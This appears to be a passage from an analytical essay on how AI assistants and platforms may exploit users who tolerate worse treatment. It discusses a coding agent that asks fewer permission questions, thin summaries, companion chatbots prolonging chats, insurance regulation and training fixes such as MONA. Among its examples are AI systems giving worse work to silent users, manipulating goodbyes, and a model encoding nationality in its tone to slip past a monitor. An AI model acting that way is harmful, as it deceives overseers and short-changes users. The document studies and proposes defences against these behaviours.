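A company can measure this difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare replies that a model wrote with and without access to personal memories. People preferred the reply with memory in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the one without in 41.9 per cent. The comparisons were limited to cases where memory had made a substantial difference, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. But a developer could run the same comparison separately for users who rarely complain, and see whether they get worse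 answers when the model has a record of them than when it has none.

One way to tell who benefits from a change is to ask whether it would still be worth making if it no longer raised the score. Remembering that a programmer uses Python would still be worthwhile, but leaving the repairs clauses out of Daniel's summary would not.

Treatment that fails all three tests is exploitation. When the tests give different results, informed endorsement should carry the most weight, because people may accept a worse service for reasons of their own, such as a lower price. The weakness of that test is that companies can easily imagine their customers would agree. The comparison with a new user guards against this because a company can't make it by guessing what people would say.

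| Treatment | Would the user endorse it, told why? | Worse than a comparable new user gets? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent asks less, and an automatic check takes over | Probably | No | Both |
| Coding agent asks less, and nothing takes over | Depends on why they approved | Yes, less protection | Both, at the user's risk |
| Thin summaries for someone who never complains | No | Yes | The score |
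| More advertisements for a patient listener | Only with something in return | Yes | The score |
| Companion prolongs a lonely user's chats | Perhaps, but less likely beforehand | Hard to say | The score, and perhaps the user |

### A coding agent that stops asking

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that asks for approval less often where the developer has approved similar actions before. For instance, after a developer approves five changes to a minor file, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again. In a test of 11 operations, it asked six times when given an invented history of a cautious developer and four times when given one of a permissive developer. Some checks remain however often the developer approves, such as the one before the agent reads a file for the first time. Developers can also inspect what the agent has inferred about them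 and revoke permissions.

Most people would probably endorse this if their approvals expressed trust, but the approvals often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent refused a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The share who refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who let their agents do anything to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as a wish for the system to decide in future.

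Whether it is exploitative to stop asking users for approval therefore depends on what replaces the requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, so a user who accepts it in place of the requests is interrupted less and better protected. The check also doesn't depend on how often that user approved things in the past. If an agent simply stopped asking users who had got tired of answering, they would lose even the small chance a fresh user has of catching a mistake. They might still say they liked the change, but here their endorsement should count only if they know about that risk.

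### Thin work and extra advertisements

Daniel's thin summaries fail on every count. The case is harder if he once asked for short answers, because he would endorse brevity and benefits from having less to read. But in *Remembered as Brief*, information that people needed for a decision disappeared, and few would endorse that. When we ask whether a user would endorse a change, we therefore have to say what the user would lose. If a summary leaves out who pays for repairs, it isn't enough to describe it as "shorter".

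Daniel could get full summaries by complaining, as Ruth does, but complaining takes work. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists the effort of giving feedback among the risks of personalised models and calls it "a form of extractive volunteer labour". A service that is careful only with users who keep correcting it penalises everyone else for not doing that labour.

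Playing extra advertisements to a patient listener is easier to defend. Suppose each advertisement causes Ruth 3 units of irritation and Daniel 1. Moving one from Ruth to Daniel reduces total irritation by 2 and costs the company nothing. If the service has to play a certain number of advertisements to stay free, it seems sensible to play them to the people who mind least.

This argument assumes that the people who object least also mind least. But a listener may dislike advertisements intensely and still stay because all their playlists are there. Even if Daniel minds less, he loses 1 unit so that Ruth is spared 3, and he gets nothing in return. The company could give him something worth 2 units, such as extra song skips, and if sparing Ruth were worth that much to the company, everyone would be better off. Daniel might then happily agree to more advertisements than a new listener hears.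 Without that compensation, the new listener gets better terms only because they haven't yet shown how patient they are.

### A companion that keeps the conversation going

A lonely user says goodnight to a chatbot companion, and it asks one more question because this user has stayed to answer before. The company's score rises with every message. But the user may enjoy talking, and the shorter conversation that a comparable new user would get is not obviously better. Two of the questions for judging exploitation therefore have no clear answer here.

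Asking users doesn't settle whether the adaptation is exploitation either, because the companion may have changed their answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a change in how people experience the company of others, but the sycophantic AI's effect on how people felt was no different from that of a neutral or challenging assistant. Someone could therefore become more dependent on a companion without feeling worse, and sincerely ask for longer chats as a result.

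An endorsement should count only if this person would have given it before the habit formed, or would give it the next morning, knowing the reason for the companion's behavior. Many lonely people would gladly agree to a companion that talks for as long as they want, but far fewer would agree to one that keeps them talking at bedtime because they have trouble leaving. Staying up for that extra question is a concession like Daniel's silence, and a companion that learns to ask it of the people least able to say goodnight is exploiting them, even if they enjoy the conversation.

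## Rules that limit what a system may do with what it learns

A company can promise not to exploit a customer's patience, but the company in the pricing example had a reason to break such a promise once it knew what each customer would pay. A regulator can remove that reason by punishing companies that break the promise. Since January 2022, for example, the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new customers.

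A similar rule would give the company in the pricing example the commitment it lacked. Seventy per cent of its customers valued the service at 10 and the rest at 6. Under the rule, anyone who refused the first price would still count as a new customer in the second period, so the company couldn't offer them a price of 6 without also offering it to everyone who bought. It would charge everyone 10, because it earns more at that price than at 6. High-value customers would then gain nothing by refusing the first price, and the company would earn 10.5 per customer, the same as with a binding promise.

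The rule stops the company from using its records against individual customers, but whether they benefit depends on the price it then charges everyone.

### What happened to insurance prices

The FCA tried to anticipate how insurers might avoid the rule. *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* requires an insurer to count discounts, cashback and vouchers in a new customer's price, though it may ignore free toys. The insurer must assume that a renewing customer arrived through the same channel as when they first bought, such as a particular price comparison website. If it has stopped selling a policy to new customers, it must use the price of the closest product it still sells. Giving long-standing customers worse service or cover also counts as evidence of a breach, even if their price stays the same.

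Insurers may still use what they learn about risk, such as data from a device that records how someone drives, even if this raises the price. They may also charge loyal customers less than new ones. The rule restricts them only from using what they learn about how much a customer will put up with to charge that customer more.

Chan and colleagues evaluated the rule in July 2025, using records on about a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. The table shows the average prices they found, not adjusted for inflation.

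| | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, existing customers went from paying £95.38 more than new ones to paying £49.17 more. Nearly all of the narrowing came from higher prices for new customers, although inflation was high, so an unchanged price was a saving in real terms for existing ones. In motor insurance, existing customers went from paying £20.76 less than new ones to paying £109.19 less. That wider gap is a good sign, because existing customers are much safer to insure and had not been getting the benefit.

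These averages can't show what prices would have been without the rule. The rule applied to every insurer at once, so Chan and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared types of policy that had a lot of price walking before the rule with types that had little. They estimated that the rule cut motor insurance prices by an average of £6.63 per policy (range £0.68 to £12.59), or about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). They found no significant effect on home insurance prices. The method would miss any effect that was the same for all types of policy, and the data didn't show which groups of customers gained or lost.

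The evidence that price walking declined is stronger than the evidence that customers as a whole saved money. Margins still rose slightly the longer customers stayed, but insurers could usually give the FCA a legitimate reason. For example, people who choose a policy for its low price are more likely to leave, so those who remain tend to be on policies with higher margins. Most of the breaches the FCA found were pricing errors.

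### How insurers adapted

An insurer that must charge everyone the same price for a product has less reason to use that product to compete for new customers. Suppose 1,000 customers will renew at £500 without looking elsewhere, each policy costs £400 to provide, and a price of £450 would attract 200 new customers. At £500 the insurer earns £100,000. At £450 it earns only £60,000, because it has to give the 1,000 existing customers the lower price too. But if it launches a nearly identical policy at £450 and leaves the old one at £500, it earns £110,000.

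*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 8 million motor insurance enquiries on the price comparison website Compare the Market. After the rule took effect, policies that already had many customers of a given type became less likely to be the cheapest quote for new customers of that type. The largest third of insurers by existing customers raised their number of products from about four to six, while the others hardly changed theirs.

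Coen and colleagues also looked at people who bought a policy and searched again a year later. The median customer would have paid 40 per cent more by keeping the same policy than by taking the cheapest quote. Some had initially chosen a more expensive policy, perhaps for its features, but the figure was still above 20 per cent after allowing for that. The study has no equivalent figure from before 2022, so the rule may have reduced the cost of staying, but a large cost remained. The price gap between customers' own policies and their insurer's cheapest one was bigger when the insurer had launched a new product, which supports the explanation that new products helped insurers keep charging existing customers more.

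The rule also affected people before they had shown any loyalty. Coen and colleagues used customers' characteristics to predict who was unlikely to search again. Between 2019 and 2021, as the rule approached, the cheapest quotes for these people rose relative to those for others. Insurers had less reason to attract them with a discount because the rule would soon prevent insurers from recovering it through higher renewal prices. Some of the people the FCA wanted to protect therefore paid more at the start, in return for smaller increases later.

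### Comparing a patient user with a new one

An equal-treatment rule would bar an assistant from treating a user worse than a comparable new user because of what that user has accepted in the past. A developer could test this by replaying real requests from people who rarely complain, once with the user's full record and once without the record of what they had accepted. Both runs would keep wishes the user had stated, such as "use Python". Graders who didn't know which answer was which would check both against a list of what a complete answer should contain. For Daniel's lease, the list would include the clauses on repairs.

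The test needs a fairly large sample. If 80 per cent of summaries are complete without the record and 70 per cent with it, about 290 summaries of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take about 6,500 of each. A large company could easily generate that many, but an outside researcher might struggle to.

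The model keeps what it learned in training even after the record is removed. If it learned that polite people rarely object, it would give Daniel's message a thin summary whether or not it had the record, and the test would show no difference. The developer should therefore also rewrite the request in a blunter tone and see whether the summary improves.

Outsiders can't remove a user's record, but they can test for a ratchet by sending the same requests from several accounts. On one account they would object to every poor answer, and on another they would accept everything. After a few weeks, they would send the same new request from both accounts and from a fresh one. If the answer on the second account was worse than the answer on the fresh one, that would be evidence of a ratchet. We have found no study so far that audits an assistant this way.

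Even a well-designed test would miss some harm. A company could give everybody thinner summaries, or sell a cheaper plan with thin work and let its least attentive customers end up on it, as some insurers may have done with their new products. The assistant could also record silence as a preference. If it notes that Daniel "prefers brief answers" because he never complained about one, a test that keeps his preferences will also keep the result of the ratchet. Auditors would have to trace each remembered preference back to something the user said.

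### Why the burden moves to other users

A broader rule could require the platform to treat everyone the same, whatever cues they show. In the threshold example, the platform asked for 0.6 from the 40 per cent of users whose cue suggested they were tolerant, and 0.3 from the rest. If it must ask everyone for the same amount, it does best by asking for 0.5. The table shows the result for 100 users.

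| | Separate demands | One demand |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on the 40 users with the cue | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| How many of them stay | 40 | 40 |
| Demand on the 60 users without the cue | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How many of them stay | 30 | 10 |
| Platform's total reward per period | 33 | 25 |

The tolerant users are better off, but five-sixths of the others now leave. Half of the others would have left at a demand of 0.3 anyway, so the rule drives out 20 people who would have stayed and raises the demand on the 10 who remain.

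The burden moves because the rule requires the same demand of everyone but doesn't limit how high that demand can be. A demand of 0.3 would keep 70 users but earn the platform only 21, compared with 25 at 0.5. The platform therefore gives up some intolerant users to earn more from the tolerant ones. A regulator could prevent this by capping the demand, but it would need to know roughly what users can bear, and a cap set too low could make the service not worth running.

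A rule modelled on the insurance one would leave this example unchanged. New users with the cue would also face 0.6, so the platform would already be treating established users no worse than comparable new ones. Such a rule stops demands from rising after a user arrives. Regulators who also want to stop targeting that starts on the first day need the broader rule, which may leave less tolerant users worse off.

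Equal treatment under the narrower rule prevents little useful personalisation, because an assistant can still follow stated wishes and treat established users better than new ones. The broader rule prevents more, because some cues that predict tolerance also show what people need. For example, someone in a hurry who wants a short answer may write in short sentences.

### Learning from the group and forgetting the individual

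A system can also learn from its users as a group without acting on any one person's record. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes sellers who set each bidder's minimum price from the other bidders' bids. A bidder's own bids then don't affect their minimum price, so they have less reason to bid low.

The method works poorly for the seller when one bidder values the item far more than the others do. If four advertisers value a space at about 1 and a fifth values it at 5, the fifth advertiser's minimum price stays near 1. Nedelec and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, since sellers have the most to gain from adjusting prices when bidders differ. The same limitation protects an unusually tolerant user, because the system never learns how much more that person would tolerate.

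Users who resemble the majority get less protection. In the earlier example, the system did better with thin summaries if users complained less than 25 per cent of the time. Typical users complained 40 per cent of the time and Daniel 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of users are like Daniel, the average is 38.5 per cent, so a system that treats everyone alike gives everyone full summaries. If 60 per cent are like him, the average falls to 22 per cent, so everyone gets thin ones, including Ruth, whose complaints no longer protect her.

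This approach also prevents the system from learning harmless things that people reveal through their behaviour but never state. LinkedIn's notification limits, for instance, would go back to being the same for everyone unless members set their own. An assistant could still follow a request for short answers, but it couldn't infer that preference from someone's behaviour.

Deleting records or giving them less weight as they age is a milder measure, which limits how long a concession can count against someone. In the example based on Weitzman's model, an extra tonne of output cost the manager 50 roubles in later bonuses because it kept raising his target for years. If planners could use each year's output only to set the next year's target, the cost would fall to about 27 roubles. The extra tonne would then be worth 33 roubles to him instead of 10, so he would still have some reason to hold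 back output, but less than before.

How well deletion works depends on how quickly the system can learn again. Suppose an assistant needs ten exchanges to recognise that Daniel won't object, and he has five a week. If the company deletes his record every four weeks, he is protected half the time. If the assistant can tell from a single hurried message that he won't object, deletion doesn't help him. Deleting the record also doesn't undo any training that has already used it.

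If the system deleted everything it learned, users would have to keep repeating their preferences. Ruth would have to complain again every few weeks to keep getting thorough summaries. A better rule would delete what users accepted without comment and keep what they asked for or objected to. The system would then mainly lose preferences that users had shown only through their behaviour.

### Limiting one person's influence with differential privacy

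Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an algorithm does. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, the probability of any outcome with one set is at most e^ε times its probability with the other. At ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, so nobody's data can raise the probability of any outcome by more than about a tenth. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise to their calculations.

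The same limit reduces what people can gain by hiding what they would pay, an idea that McSherry and Talwar developed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). In the pricing example, a high-value customer can gain at most 4 in the second period. If the company chooses that period's price with ε = 0.1, refusing the first price can raise the customer's expected second-period gain by at most about 0.42, which is worth 0.21 today. The customer will therefore accept any first price up to about 9.8, compared with 8 under ordinary tracking. *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy et al., 2019) applies the idea to repeated auctions in which the seller learns from past bids but bidders have little reason to distort them.

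The guarantee has to cover a person's whole record. If a company protects each reaction separately at ε = 0.1, the limit for someone with 100 reactions is ε = 10. That gives no real protection, because one person's record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000.

Differential privacy guards against escalation but does little against targeting. If thousands of polite users accept thin summaries, the algorithm can still learn this pattern, because it doesn't depend on any one person. It can then apply the pattern to Daniel without using his record. A company could comply with a strict privacy rule and still give him worse work from his first day.

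The guarantee severely limits personalisation. If it covers Daniel's own answers, an assistant cannot remember his wishes and act on them, because his data would then strongly affect those answers. A company could keep personal memory outside the guarantee, but would then need another rule for what the memory may contain. The noise also hides the needs of small groups. If only a handful of users want leases explained under an unusual area of law, a system that limits each person's influence may never learn to help them.

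### Telling users, or banning the practice

Disclosure rules let a company keep using what it has learned as long as it tells people. According to Consumer Reports' *Is That Price Personalized?*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, says companies must disclose personalised prices. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that disclosure isn't enough and that the FTC should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give people control over how their data affects prices.

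In November 2026, New York's city council voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Seattle had adopted a similar ban the month before. Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* describes a bill that would make New York the third state to ban individualized prices for certain products and services.

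The New York City measure exempts genuine and transparent discounts, including loyalty programmes. This keeps offers that many customers like, but it could also bring back the practice the council wants to end. Charging everyone 10 and sending a voucher for 4 to people who refused has the same effect as charging them 6 and everyone else 10. Whether the exemption allows this depends largely on which discounts the city accepts as genuine. The FCA avoided this problem by counting vouchers for new customers as part of the new-customer price.

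Laws about prices also don't cover Daniel's problem, because he and Ruth pay the same subscription but he gets less for it. The British insurance rule comes closer because it treats worse service for long-standing customers as evidence of a breach.

Disclosure can help people who know what to do with it. Bonatti and Cisternas found that consumers who can see their scores are better able to resist high prices than those who can't. But Daniel would learn almost nothing from a notice that an assistant "personalises answers using your activity". He would need to know that his summaries were shorter because he hadn't complained, see a full summary beside them, and have an easy way to change the setting.

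Such a notice doesn't directly reduce useful personalisation, but it may do so indirectly, because users who learn that silence counts against them have a reason to complain about good answers as well as bad ones. Shoppers in Porat's study turned down worthwhile purchases more often once they knew that their decisions could affect later prices. A company that disclosed the practice but kept it could therefore get less reliable feedback from everyone. If the company stopped counting silence, users would no longer have this reason to complain.

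### Algorithms that users have no reason to outwit

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) sets a standard for results instead of restricting particular uses of data. In the paper's model, a platform announces how it will choose what to show a user, and the user decides how to respond. The platform keeps updating its picture of the user from those responses.

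They call a platform κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. The user can't get a higher long-run payoff by acting strategically than by acting naively.
2. The naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ.

If the platform's beliefs could settle in more than one way, both conditions assume the outcome that is worst for the user. The payoffs are the user's own, so a platform can be trustworthy for one person and not for another.

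The second condition is needed because a platform can meet the first by treating people badly whatever they do. If an assistant gave everyone thin summaries, Daniel would have no reason to complain strategically, but his payoff would be low. An assistant that gave full summaries only to people who complained would fail the first condition even if Daniel never thought of complaining, so the definition covers naive users as well as strategic ones.

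In the threshold example, a constant demand of 0.5 meets the first condition for everyone. If a user's payoff is the threshold minus the demand, or zero after leaving, someone with a threshold of 0.9 gets 0.4 in each period and someone with a threshold of 0.5 gets zero. The platform is therefore 0.4-trustworthy for the first user and 0-trustworthy for the second. The definition leaves open how large κ should be, so a regulator or company would still have to decide what users are owed.

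Cen and colleagues argue that platforms have a selfish reason to meet this standard. Suppose a listener enjoys a song but doesn't click "like" because the service would then play too many similar ones. The service concludes that the listener dislikes the song, and will be misled by that conclusion if it later switches to an algorithm that doesn't overreact to likes. Cen and colleagues prove that when users are strategic, even a small change to the algorithm can make predictions from old data badly wrong. This gives a company a good reason to be fair to strategic users, but not to Daniel, whose naive reactions remain easy to use.

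The standard can allow much useful personalisation. Cen and colleagues describe someone who sometimes wants light videos and sometimes serious ones. If the platform can recognise only one taste, this person may have to keep two accounts. A platform that recognised both would be more personal and more trustworthy. But a company has to know what really benefits each user, and the definition treats the user's payoffs as fixed, although an assistant may change them.

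Their two practical suggestions are to offer several algorithms and to make feedback easy and effective. An assistant could have a quick mode and a thorough one, so Daniel could choose a short summary on a busy day without teaching the system that he will always accept one. But choices can also sort people by how much attention they pay, as the insurers' new products did. If the company made quick mode the default for users who rarely complain, Daniel would get short summaries again unless he knew he could change the setting.

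## Training objectives that do not reward taking more from tolerant users

A company can change its training objective so that taking more from a tolerant user no longer raises the system's score. If it instead forbids thin summaries for patient users but training still rewards them, it has to keep detecting violations.

### Acceptance is not approval

The easiest change is to redefine what the system counts as success. Zou and colleagues tested this on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users. The ranking model for one of the app's recommendation lists had treated every click as a success. The researchers instead counted a click as full interest if the person then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did, and as tolerance if they watched a smaller share.

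The researchers tried two ways of using the tolerated videos. In April and May 2024, they treated these videos as evidence of disinterest, just like videos the person hadn't clicked. In August and September, they treated them as weak evidence of interest and gave them less weight the further the viewing fell below the person's own average. They tested each method for seven days on each of two groups of 80,000 users, alongside control groups of similar size. The main measure was next-day retention, the share of one day's users who were active again the next day.

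| How training counted tolerated videos | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterest, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Disinterest, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

These rises are small next to the daily variation, which ranged from a fall of 1.82 per cent to a rise of 2.70 per cent. Retention was higher than in the control group on 21 of the 28 days. The unweighted average over all 28 days was a rise of about 0.5 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.2 if the days are independent. So the change probably helped, but we can't tell from this test which method works better or whether the gain would last for months.

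In three of the four groups, people also spent less time on the platform. Zou and colleagues suggest that the new ranking cut viewing that had added time but no value. The rise in retention fits that explanation, though they didn't ask users how satisfied they were. A platform that measured success in minutes watched would have seen a loss and might have dropped the new ranking.

The same fix is harder to apply to an assistant. Suppose the company stopped counting Daniel's silence as approval and instead counted it slightly against every answer. Daniel is silent after full summaries too, so full and thin summaries would lose about the same amount, and thin ones would keep the advantage of using less computing time. Relabelling works only if people behave differently towards things they want and things they tolerate. Viewing time often shows this difference, but for Daniel the company would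 need another sign, such as whether he went back to the lease after reading the summary.

### Whether retention is a safe target

Rewarding retention instead of clicks does little for the most tolerant users, because they stay even when a service wastes their time. Retention still seems a better objective than clicks for other users, who tend to leave such services.

In the threshold example, the platform does best by demanding 0.6 from users with the cue and 0.3 from the others, whose thresholds run from 0 to 0.6. If the platform also gets a bonus of 0.2 for each user who stays, demanding x from users without the cue earns it an average of (x + 0.2)(0.6 − x)/0.6, which is largest when x is 0.2. Users with the cue all stay at 0.6 already, so asking less of them would earn no extra bonus. The bonus therefore lowers the demand only on users who might leave, and the gap between the two groups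 grows from 0.3 to 0.4.

If the bonus were the platform's only reward, it could not do better than to demand nothing from anyone. But real services have other ways to keep people. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports interviews about the use of chatbots for mental health support. One participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions", and another had learned how character chatbots manipulate goodbyes and was using them less. If a company trained on retention, the second participant's reduced use would count against such tactics, but everyone who stayed to answer one more question would count in their favour. Zou and colleagues similarly note of their own measure that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

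Retention is easy to measure because a company only has to know whether each user came back. But like a lack of complaints, it doesn't distinguish satisfied users from resigned ones.

### Charging the system for what it asks

A more direct approach is to lower the reward to account for the burden the system places on the user. In the threshold example, the burden is the demand itself.

A penalty proportional to the demand doesn't change which demand is best for the platform unless it cancels the platform's entire gain. For example, if the penalty is half the demand, the platform keeps 0.5x instead of x from each user who stays. This halves the reward from every possible demand, so the same demand is still best. If the penalty equals the gain, the platform gets zero reward from every demand, and if the penalty is larger, the platform does best by demanding nothing.

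The answer does change if the charge grows faster than the demand. If the charge for a demand of x is x², the platform keeps x − x² from each user who stays. Everyone with the cue accepts demands up to 0.6, and x − x² is largest at 0.5, so the demand on them falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Of the users without the cue, a share (0.6 − x)/0.6 accept a demand of x. The platform therefore maximises (x − x²)(0.6 − x), which multiplies out to 0.6x − 1.6x² + x³. Its slope, 0.6 − 3.2x + 3x², reaches zero when x is about 0.24, so that is the demand on users without the cue.

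The charge helps both groups, but the gap shrinks only from 0.3 to 0.26, and tolerant users still face about twice the demand. Doubling the charge narrows the gap to 0.07 but removes nearly half the platform's original gain.

Penalizing the gap itself can lead the platform to ask more of the other users rather than less of the tolerant ones. Suppose the platform loses half the difference between the two demands for each tolerant user. Raising the lower demand slightly above 0.3 barely lowers the reward from the other users, because 0.3 was already the best demand for them and the reward is nearly flat around it. The platform therefore raises the lower demand to 0.4 and leaves the higher one at 0.6.

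| Reward for each user who stays | Demand on users with the cue | Demand on users without it | Share of users without it who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| The demand, plus 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% |
| The demand, minus half of it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| The demand, minus its square | 0.5 | 0.24 | 60% |
| The demand, minus twice its square | 0.25 | 0.18 | 70% |
| The demand, minus half the gap for tolerant users | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |

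A fixed penalty could be enough for Daniel. In the earlier example, a thin summary gained 0.6 points on average with him. If the company deducted more than 0.6 points whenever a summary left out something important, full summaries would score better even with him. For someone who never complains, the penalty would have to exceed the full 1 point that a thin summary gains by saving computing time.

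The company can set such a penalty without knowing how patient the user is, and it must not base the penalty on signs of patience. If it estimated the burden from complaints, there would be almost no penalty for burdening Daniel, who rarely complains. The company does have to know what the user needed, because a summary that omits the repairs clauses doesn't burden someone who only wanted to know the rent.

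### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

Charges on each demand don't address a system that gains by making people more tolerant. The preference-shift penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated recommenders could. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and score each item the person chooses by how well it matches them. The new objective adds up three versions of that score:

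score(u_t) + ν₁ × score(u₀) + ν₂ × score(u_t, random)

The first score uses the person's current preferences, the second uses the preferences they started with, and the third uses those they would have developed by now with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third scores count, and in the experiments all three counted equally. A system that changes people's tastes to suit its recommendations does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

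In the simulation, when a recommender was trained only on long-run engagement, its recommendations scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower, but the recommendations scored well by all three sets of preferences.

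Averaging a user's current rating with two baseline ratings protects him from becoming more tolerant, but not from a system that exploits tolerance he already had. Suppose Daniel would always rate a full summary 8 out of 10. He would rate a thin one 4 at first, but 7 after a year of getting used to them. If the computing time saved by a thin summary is worth 2 points, then after a year it beats the full one by 9 to 8. Averaging his current 7 with the two baseline ratings, both 4, gives 5. Adding the 2 points brings the thin summary to 7, so the full one wins. But if Daniel had been tolerant enough to rate thin summaries 7 from the start, all three ratings would be 7 and the thin summary would still win.

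This approach also requires the company to predict how preferences would change under a recommender it hasn't used, which means assuming how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on 7,500 simulated histories. It ranked the recommenders correctly but was least accurate about the unpenalised one, which the company most needs to detect. It estimated that recommender's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised one, 15.15, was close to the true 15.52. For an assistant, the assumption about choices would have to cover what a user's silence reveals about what they wanted, which the company doesn't know.

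### Removing the incentive to act through tolerance

Another approach makes the system indifferent to its effect on a chosen variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, and tolerance seems to be another, since it is hard to specify in a reward function how patient a user should be.

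An ordinary system chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, counting everything the action leads to. If Z is the user's tolerance, part of that reward may arrive by way of Z, because an action that makes the user more tolerant makes later demands pay better. The path-specific objective cuts that route:

- ordinary objective: maximise the expected value of U(a, Z after a)
- path-specific objective: maximise the expected value of U(a, Z after a default action)

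The training objective calculates the reward as if the user's tolerance had changed the way it would have after a harmless default action, so the system gains nothing by changing tolerance. The system still gets credit for the action's other effects. Designers can estimate how tolerance would have changed by simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how tolerance normally changes, or assuming it stays at its present value.

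The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The agent earns 1 for taking the long way, because the ice cream melts, and 10 for taking the short way, but somebody is standing on that path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

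The objective removes the reason to make Daniel more patient, but a system that finds him already patient can still give him thin summaries. To prevent this, a developer could score every summary as if its reader complained at the typical rate of 40 per cent. A thin summary would then lose 0.6 points with Daniel, as it does with other people. In the threshold example, this amounts to ignoring the cue and asking everyone for 0.5, which drives away many of the less tolerant users, as a rule requiring equal demands does.

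The method also protects people only if the variable is stable, meaning that the system is unlikely to harm it by accident. In a simulated recommender, the objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Tolerance may change in the same way, because people can get used to thin summaries even if the system has no reason to make that happen.

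A developer who used this objective would have to separate tolerance from everything else about the user. Daniel's hurried messages may show both that he won't complain and that he has little time to read. Ignoring them would keep the system from using information that could help it exploit him, but that information is also useful for legitimate purposes. The developer also needs a model of what would have happened after the default action, which experiments generally can't supply for effects that unfold over several steps.

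### Short horizons

Training can also give a system no reason to test users' limits in preparation for later demands, by never rewarding it for later results. In the threshold example without the cue, half of the users stay after an excessive demand. A platform that takes future periods into account starts at 0.41 and raises its demand towards 0.65 on someone who accepts everything. A platform that considers only the present period asks a new user for 0.5, where x(1 − x) is largest. If the user accepts, their threshold must be between 0.5 and 1, but a higher demand would still lose more through refusals than it gained, so the platform keeps asking for 0.5.

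A platform can target users without giving up any immediate gain. The best demands for a single period are 0.6 for users with the cue and 0.3 for the others, so a short-sighted platform would choose them on the first day. It would also use anything it happened to learn. In another earlier example, the platform gained immediately by raising its demand from 0.4 to 0.7 once most of the less patient users had left. A short-sighted system that could see how long each person had stayed would do the same. A short horizon therefore stops a system from making demands in order to learn what people will tolerate, but the system can still use a record of past acceptance as a cue.

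Purely short-sighted training would also make a system worse at tasks that require planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a way around this. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for the immediate result plus the expected results of all later steps. MONA replaces the expected later results with an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. Because the overseer looks ahead, the model can learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer thinks are good.

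One of the paper's experiments resembles an assistant that keeps notes on its users. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and made an English applicant's identical figures sound doubtful, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect the hints. With MONA, the later decision no longer affected the reward for the rewriting step. The model stopped passing on nationality, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without it.

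Similarly, ordinary training could favour an assistant that writes "prefers brief answers" in Daniel's record, because the note makes thin summaries possible later. Under MONA, the assistant's reward for the note would depend only on how well an overseer thought it described Daniel's wishes.

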